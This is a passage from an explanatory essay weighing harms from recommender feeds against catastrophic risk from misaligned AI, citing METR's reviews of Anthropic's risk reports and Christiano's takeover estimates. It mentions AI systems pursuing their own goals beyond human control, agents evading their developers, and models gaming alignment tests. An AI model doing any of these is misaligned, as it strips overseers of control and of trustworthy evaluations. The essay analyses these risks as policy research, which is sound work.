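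Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call AI a possible risk factor, meaning something that makes a catastrophe from another source more likely or harder to survive. They hypothesise that the recommenders behind feeds increase polarisation and spread falsehoods, which makes elected politicians less willing to compromise and makes it harder for governments to pass laws against dangers such as climate change. In a pandemic, distrust of the authorities could also lead people to refuse masks and vaccines. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen set aside the ways in which AI might help people respond to the same dangers.

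Harms accumulate only when damage outpaces repair. In an invented example, AI reduces a society's resilience by 2 points a year, and each year the society repairs 10% of the total loss. The loss stops growing at 20 points, where annual repair equals annual damage (2 ÷ 0.10). If collapse becomes possible at 30 points, this society never reaches that threshold. But if distrust and political deadlock halve the repair rate to 5%, the same yearly damage pushes the loss towards 40 points, and it passes 30 after about 27 years. The example shows why Kasirzadeh puts so much emphasis on a system's capacity to correct itself.

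### What would support each link

The argument is only as strong as the links between a ranked feed and a collapse:

| Link | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking makes people more hostile or worse informed | Trials that change the ranking and measure both | Mixed: hostile posts cooled feelings on X, but removing ranking on Facebook did not change attitudes |
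| Hostile or misinformed voters make governments less able to act | Comparisons of legislatures whose voters got ranked feeds at different times | None from the feed trials, and American polarisation was growing long before feeds |
| Distrust and deadlock make a shock worse | Comparisons of how places with different levels of trust coped with the same shock | Plausible after Covid-19, but the trials don't connect it to ranking |
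| The damage becomes permanent | Almost nothing could show this in advance | Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity recovered |

The effects in the first row can also be a mix of harm and benefit. People who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarised but knew less about the news, so without the platform people might compromise more easily but understand less about what they were voting on.

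Even small effects on polarisation can matter. Suppose an increase of one standard deviation would raise the chance that a country mishandles a severe pandemic from 20% to 30%, and that mishandling it would cause a million additional deaths. If smaller increases had proportionate effects, ranking that added 0.03 standard deviations, about the least the Facebook trial could detect, would raise the chance by 0.3 percentage points, which means 3,000 more deaths on average in each such pandemic. This is a serious harm, but far short of the end of civilisation. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that people survive, and the evidence about feeds fits that version more easily.

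Kasirzadeh also claims that harms from different sources make one another worse, which trials of a single harm can't test. Researchers could test this by dividing users into four groups that see fewer scam ads, fewer hostile posts, fewer of both or no change. Suppose trust in public institutions rises by 1 point with fewer scam ads and by 2 points with fewer hostile posts. If both changes together raise it by 3 points, the harms simply add up, but if they raise it by 5, the harms reinforce each other, as she predicts. None of the trials described in earlier sections combined changes to ads and posts in this way.

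The last row of the table is the hardest for the argument to answer. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were far less connected than ours, and she cites Covid-19 as a regional crisis that became global. The pandemic shows how quickly a crisis can spread, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since supply chains and economies recovered within a few years and global connections also helped distribute vaccines.

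Critics also object that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to build early-warning monitoring, and she wants researchers to simulate how the harms interact. Until they do, the hypothesis is difficult to refute, because a society that hasn't collapsed may not have reached the threshold yet.

### Direct study of general AI systems

Researchers also examine the most capable AI systems directly, so the case for severe risk doesn't depend on feeds. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, as the company had said, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards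 or training. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but added that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research.

Paul Christiano gave a much starker warning in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. He saw "a high risk" that within three years AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk of such a takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also said that events of the past three to six months were roughly what he would expect to see shortly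 before something really bad happened (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who organises the lectures, was also deeply alarmed (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

Christiano's figures are expert judgement, not measurements. Cotra (2026), who also takes the danger seriously, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Models may have learned to do well on companies' alignment tests without being any safer. But Christiano's warning would still apply even if every study of feeds had found no effect.

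"Present" and "future" are poor labels for the two concerns. The states that sued Meta over young people's mental health settled three years after filing. If Christiano is right, an AI takeover could happen before a similar lawsuit filed today was resolved.

### Shared and separate remedies

Outside audits could help with both concerns, but they are much more developed for advertising. Imana and colleagues could test Facebook's ad delivery as ordinary customers and compare the results with a limit that a court can enforce. An auditor assessing whether an AI system might escape control has no such limit. Cotra thinks plans to "verify" and "audit" AI companies are premature, because the companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could check.

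Both kinds of auditor need to be independent of the company. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more non-public information for its November review, and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 had stronger publishing rights. A law protecting an auditor's right to publish could cover all of them.

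In his interview, Russell mainly asked for access to data. He said that even Facebook's own oversight board could not see the company's internal records of what people had clicked on. With those records, researchers could check whether feeds make people more predictable, which would help settle both a question about present harm and the first premise of the continuity argument. To study advanced AI, researchers need other things, such as the models themselves and the details of their training. The safeguards differ too, because releasing feed data threatens users' privacy, while criminals could obtain a leaked model.

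Liability works best for harms that leave someone able to sue. It can compensate a scam victim and give a platform a reason to check its advertisers. After an extinction nobody could sue, and well before that the damages would exceed what the company could pay. A firm worth $500 billion has no more to lose from a $50 trillion judgment than from a $500 billion one. Liability could still reduce severe risk by making companies pay for smaller accidents that have the same causes. It also works poorly for the harms in the accumulation argument, where each person's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, unless many people can sue together.

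Other remedies address only one of the two concerns. A chronological feed, a time limit or a ban on surveillance pricing would not stop a capable agent from evading its developers. Christiano wants AI companies to stop working on better algorithms, but that wouldn't remove scam ads from Facebook. Kasirzadeh proposes central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, alongside a network of regulators who watch particular sectors and share what they find.

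Some measures help with one concern but worsen the other. Jha and colleagues give the example of training chatbots to make fewer factual errors. This protects people from misinformation today, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes the systems more competent without making them easier to control.

Legislation can create a similar conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that Anthropic's draft bill on advanced AI was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic has since said that the wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. Many recent American rules on surveillance pricing come from states and cities, so a federal law on catastrophic risk could remove protections against present harms unless its drafters limited which state laws it replaced.
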